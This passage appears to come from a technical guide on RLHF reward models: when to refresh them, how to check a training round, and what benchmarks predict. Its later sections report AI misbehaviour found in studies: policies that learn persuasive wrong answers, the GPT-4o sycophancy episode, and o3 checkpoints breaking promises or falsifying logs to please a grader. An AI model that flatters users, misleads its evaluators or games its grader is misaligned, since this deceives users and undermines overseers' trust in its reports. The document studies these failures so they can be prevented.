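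This fixed reward model could not reliably score responses to complex instructions or agent tasks. When the team trained on HelpSteer3, a public dataset with varied and demanding prompts, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team settled on 75,815 simpler prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data and released the model from iteration 29. Its win rate on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. A fixed reward model can therefore be useful for a short final stage if the team chooses prompts whose responses it can score reliably.

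Yu and colleagues used a fixed AI judge to train agents to write weather forecast reports, a task with no single correct answer. The agents had first trained on weather questions with checkable answers. The judge compared each report with one by the US National Weather Service, using a six-part rubric and a count of supported and contradicted claims. A program separately checked for evidence that the agent had read current and forecast data, and a report without that evidence received a penalty even if it was fluent.

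Three meteorologists labelled 100 claims to test the judge. It agreed with each of them on 37% to 63% of the claims, while they agreed with one another on 46% to 57%. The judge was about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, but this is a low standard for a reward. The smaller agent improved after training, though the training judge gave the highest estimate of how much. The agent's score for claims rose by 67% according to that judge, and by 24% and 60% according to two others.

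Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) acted as its own critic during training, using written rubrics to compare its responses to open-ended prompts. Training continually updated the critic with results from tasks that had checkable answers. These updates can keep its judgments of correctness current without new human labels, but they provide much less information about whether people like a poem or find a reply condescending.

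### Deciding task by task

Most general-purpose models need more than one source of reward, so the choice should be made separately for each type of task.

| Task | Suitable reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with known answers | Checker |
| Code with strong, independent tests | Checker, plus rules or a fixed reward model for readability |
| Reports with a human-written reference | Fixed judge and rubric, plus a program that verifies the use of evidence |
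| Tone and helpfulness in one short final stage | Fixed reward model |
| Tone and helpfulness over several rounds or a long run | Refreshed reward model |
| Refusing harmful requests | Safety reward model, refreshed if the policy finds new ways around it |

A checker is preferable to a reward model if it covers most of what makes a response good. Before relying on it, the team should read a sample of passing responses to the hardest prompts, where the largest share of passes are false. If many of the sampled responses are wrong, improving the tests will help more than generating more samples.

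For qualities the checker doesn't measure, a fixed reward model is enough if it can still pick out good responses from the current policy. To test this, the team can have people compare the response it scores highest out of 16 with a random one from the same batch. If people prefer the highest-scoring response only about half the time, the reward model is no longer useful for selecting responses to those prompts, and the team should stop training against it or refresh it with new comparisons. If preference training will run for several rounds, a refresh is worth planning from the start, because the policy's responses will become less and less like those in the original comparisons.

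Adding a checker's score to a reward model's score can rank a well-written wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and the reward model gives up to 2 points for style. A wrong answer with a style score of 1.8 then beats a correct one with a style score of 0.5, by 1.8 to 1.5. When a policy exploits such a combination, Verma recommends making the other rewards conditional on correctness. If style counts only when an answer passes the checker, the wrong answer in this example scores 0.

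## Checking a round, and errors that another round does not correct

Each round produces a retrained reward model and a new policy, and either may be worse than its predecessor. A higher average score from the reward model is weak evidence of improvement, because training selected for that score. Better evidence comes from held-out comparisons, a second reward model, ratings from people who don't know which policy wrote a response, and tests of earlier skills. A team can check the reward model before policy training starts, to avoid wasting a training run on a faulty one.

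### Testing the retrained reward model

For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch of labels. As with Anthropic's later datasets, lower accuracy on a new batch may only mean that its comparisons are harder.

Meta's final helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate on pairs labelled "significantly better", and its accuracy fell to 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7% in the three categories of weaker preference. With equal numbers of pairs in each category, its overall accuracy would be 66%. If the responses became more alike, so that the categories made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the batch from strongest preference to weakest, the same reward model would score 62%. Splitting the results by strength of preference would show that the reward model had not become less accurate within any category.

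Reward model errors matter most on pairs labeled "significantly better", because they can put a clearly worse response into the training set. When two responses are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one loses little quality.

When the team tests the old and new reward models on the same comparisons, it should count how often the models disagree. Suppose they disagree on 171 of 1,000 comparisons, and the new model is right on 101 of these and the old one on 70. The new model is then 3.1 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of √171/1,000, or 1.3 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and the team might dismiss a real improvement as noise.

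### A second reward model and a blind comparison

Next, a second reward model scores both policies' responses to the same prompts. If the gain is much smaller than under the reward model used in training, the new policy may be exploiting errors in the training reward model. Meta ran this check with a reward model trained on varied public comparisons. It saw no divergence and suggested that its repeated updates may have helped prevent it.

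Agreement between two reward models is weaker evidence when they share a base model or labellers. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A good second model therefore starts from a different base model and is trained on data from different labellers.

The choice of judge can greatly affect results, as Llama 2's comparisons with ChatGPT show. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 higher on both helpfulness and safety after version 3. When GPT-4 was the judge, with the two responses in random order, the lead was smaller, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate human test on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest model won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the human results were much closer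 than those from either automatic judge.

To decide a round, people compare responses from the new policy and the previous one, in random order and without being told which is which. This takes more judgements than teams might expect. If people truly prefer the new policy 55% of the time, a test with 200 judgements, not counting ties, will miss the difference about 70% of the time. Reducing that risk to 20% takes about 780 judgements.

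Meta got some of this information at no extra cost by including both the new and the previous model when it collected the next batch of comparisons, but those results arrive a batch late. Meta's raters also agreed with one another less when two models were closely matched, as successive policies usually are.

### Length, diversity and earlier skills

People may prefer the new policy only because its answers are longer. To check, the team can recalculate the win rate using only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%. It can also repeat the diversity count from earlier rounds, with the same prompts and number of samples.

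To check that earlier skills survive, the team needs to reuse the same test prompts each round, adding more whenever a skill appears or disappears. Llama 2's developers noticed the loss of rhyming by reading outputs, and their large human evaluation contained no coding or reasoning prompts. Someone should still read a few hundred responses each round, because a test set covers only failures that someone anticipated.

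### From results to a decision

Suppose a team has finished its fourth round and gets these invented results.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy on 500 clear preferences | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Reward model accuracy on 500 slight preferences | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Policy's average score, training reward model | 0 | +0.60 standard deviations |
| Policy's average score, second reward model | 0 | +0.10 standard deviations |
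| Wins in 600 blind human comparisons (120 ties) | 230 | 250 |
| Wins among pairs of similar length | 56 | 44 |
| Average response length | 310 words | 420 words |
| Different answers among 16 samples | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Translation prompts passed, out of 400 | 288 | 256 |

The retrained reward model has improved by 3.1 points overall, as in the earlier example, but the policy has not improved. The new policy won 250 of the decisive comparisons, or 52%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so people may have no preference. The policy's gain on the second reward model is a sixth of its gain on the first. Its answers are 35% longer, and its small lead disappears when the two answers are similar in length. Translation has fallen by 8 points, more than twice the standard error.

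The team should roll back to the previous policy but keep the new comparisons and reward model. It should then collect labels on pairs that compare the rejected policy's long answers with the previous policy's shorter ones, to correct any length bias. It can also add saved translations from earlier rounds back into the fine-tuning data. Nothing in the table suggests that the existing labels are wrong, so relabelling them would waste money.

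Other patterns call for other decisions.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The reward model improves, people prefer the new policy, and no important skill declines | Accept |
| The reward model does not improve on clear preferences, or experts reject many of the labels | Relabel before training the policy |
| The reward model improves, but people don't prefer the new policy or an important skill declines | Roll back the policy and keep the comparisons |
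| Two corrected attempts in a row bring no gain that people can detect | Stop and release the best policy so far |

The limit of two attempts depends on the budget and has no theoretical basis. A team should write down whatever limits it picks before seeing the results, because after an expensive round it is tempting to find a reason to accept it.

### What reward model benchmarks can predict

Public benchmarks test reward models on ready-made comparisons, which takes less compute than training a policy against each model. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

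The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. But they deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones gave too many correct answers among their 16 for the choice to matter. The correlation may therefore be lower in later rounds, when the policy has improved.

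The results with PPO were different. The researchers trained the same policy against 17 reward models, and the table below shows five of them. The averages in the last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
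| Tulu base, matching prompts, high score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu base, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct base | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

With a matching base model and matching prompts, every reward model that scored between about 50 and 69 led to nearly the same PPO result. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, and training against it barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so even a model this closely related can be a poor match. Only three of the 17 reward models had a Llama Instruct base, which is too few to establish why. The researchers advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model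 to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) give one reason why a reward model's accuracy predicts so little about the results of reinforcement learning. Training makes a response more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose that average is 1.0, and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a worse one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but training will generally make both responses less likely, so ranking them wrongly does little harm. The same applies to rejection sampling, where a response with a below-average score is almost never selected.

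Their adjusted accuracy ignores such errors. They trained each of four small policies against 13 reward models, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It is worth calculating on held-out comparisons because it requires only a few samples from the policy per prompt, but it can't replace testing the trained policy.

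Like the critique-writing judges described earlier, reward models can choose correctly for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The two models' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained against one kept improving, while a policy trained against the other collapsed, even though its reward kept rising.

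An AI judge compared the reasoning behind each correct choice with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, 59% of the second model's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the first. For example, a reward model might score a sympathetic reply higher because it contains bullet points. That rule gives the right label for this pair, but a policy can exploit it by adding bullet points everywhere. Comparing two reward models can't prove that the reasoning caused the collapse, but reading the explanations for a sample of correct choices takes little extra work.

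### Errors that labellers share

Checks that rely on human judgement assume that people can recognise the better response. If labellers share an error, the held-out comparisons contain it too, so a reward model that learns the error becomes more accurate on those comparisons.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than mistakes most labellers share. Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 70% of the time and otherwise slip at random. The reward model learns a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of the correct answer. If the wrong answer is instead so well argued that 60% of labellers prefer it, the model learns a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer. Going from 100 such labels to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that 60% from 4.9 percentage points to 0.5, so the extra labels make the mistaken estimate more precise without correcting it.

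In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that ordinary RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers without anyone intending it. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run them.

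The reading task had two versions, one using a reward model trained on general chat preferences and the other using one trained on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
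|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they had not become careless.

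The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognise as wrong.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. Those policies did become more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often, so the problem came from the original reward rather than from PPO.

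The experiment did not include a reward model refresh. The two learned reward models had been trained on other models' answers, so some of the failure may have come from an outdated reward model, which new comparisons can correct. But new comparisons help only if labellers reject the misleading answers, and these evaluators accepted more of them from the model after training than before, so a refresh based on their judgements could have strengthened the error.

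### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Labellers can also share a bias towards agreeable responses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Models trained on such preferences can become *sycophantic*, meaning they flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

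On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

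For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 1.5. If the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user rating, the honest reply scores higher only when w is below 0.6. A team can make the flattering reply score higher by raising w above 0.6, without changing either reward.

OpenAI's release checks did not catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded, so it was not an independent check.

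OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block releases over problems with behaviour, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. A team running its own rounds can test for sycophancy by asking the same factual question twice, with the user favouring a different answer each time, and counting how often the policy changes its answer to match the user's. Testing whether the policy encourages anger or impulsive decisions requires separate prompts and people to read the responses.

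The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates their effects. The case shows that a new source of feedback can cause an error that the previous rewards had held in check. The same risk arises when a team changes labellers or guidelines for a reward model refresh.

### Policies that follow the grader

Even if every label is right, a policy may learn to produce whatever its grader rewards rather than what its developers want. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two cases by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

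The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then shows more of the behavior its documents said the grader rewarded than the other copy does, the grader's supposed preference is influencing the model more than the leadership's.

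They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
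|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test that involved falsifying logs gave a similar pattern. Another test used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, leadership and an invented EU law, although the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The balance among the other three changed much less.

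These results come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code scorer. Højmark and colleagues did not test reward model retraining, so the study does not show that retraining causes or worsens this tendency. It also does not show that a few rounds of rejection sampling would have the same effect as a long reinforcement learning run.

A successful check does not prove that a policy will behave the same way outside the test. Suppose a refreshed reward model starts to penalise broken promises, and the next policy keeps its promises in every test. The policy may have become more honest in general, or it may keep promises only where it has learned to expect the grader to reward honesty. More labels from the same kind of test cannot distinguish these two cases, because both policies would get the same labels.

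Telling the policy in the prompt what the grader wants is not a reliable test either, because Højmark and colleagues found that models recognised such prompts as tests and answered accordingly. Their method avoids this by fine-tuning the information into the weights, which takes about 20 million tokens for each copy. A team could repeat it after each round to see whether the grader's influence is growing. The researchers suggest this use as a possible early warning of reward hacking, but they had not yet validated it.

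### Remedies and their evidence

The most direct remedy for shared labelling errors is to have experts recheck a sample of labels with more time and better tools. The sample should favour responses with very high scores, which are the most likely to contain persuasive mistakes.

Adding a few expert labels to a large pool may not be enough. If 60% of 1,000 ordinary labels on a certain kind of question favour the wrong answer, and experts are right 95% of the time, the team would need 223 expert labels before the combined pool favoured the correct answer. Even then, the reward model would score the correct answer only slightly higher. If the team instead dropped the ordinary labels on those questions and trained on the 223 expert ones, the reward model would score the correct answer 2.9 higher than the wrong one.

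The Skywork results described earlier support giving labellers search engines, code execution and AI assistance. But that study measured benchmark scores and did not use answers from a policy trained to persuade the same labellers.

More time alone may not be enough. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task-specific reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, but the policy trained against it still misled evaluators. Those people had not seen this policy's arguments, so unhurried labels on its newest responses might still help. The study also did not compare more and less skilled evaluators.

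AI systems can help labellers by criticising a response, arguing for the opposing answer, breaking the task into parts or writing tests. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A team can run that test by collecting persuasive wrong answers from its latest policy, confirming separately that they are wrong, and measuring how many labellers accept with and without the assistance.

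Another approach is to train the reward model on reasons as well as labels. Lai and colleagues rewarded theirs only when it chose the right response and its explanation matched a reference. On one benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gave unsound reasons for 29% of its correct choices, compared with 47% for a model rewarded for the label alone. They also report better policies in mathematics and science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. However, an AI model wrote the reference explanations, and for many pairs it had been given the label beforehand. If that label was wrong, the reference would justify the mistake.

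Automatic detection has done less well. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that reads a model's internal activations on their own policies, and it was little better than guessing at which programs were wrong. The same method can identify deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly.

A strong checker remains the best-supported remedy where one exists, as the control run on actual correctness showed. For other prompts, if experts cannot agree on the better answer even with time and tools, the team should leave those prompts out of reward model training, because labels on them would mostly teach the policy what people find convincing.
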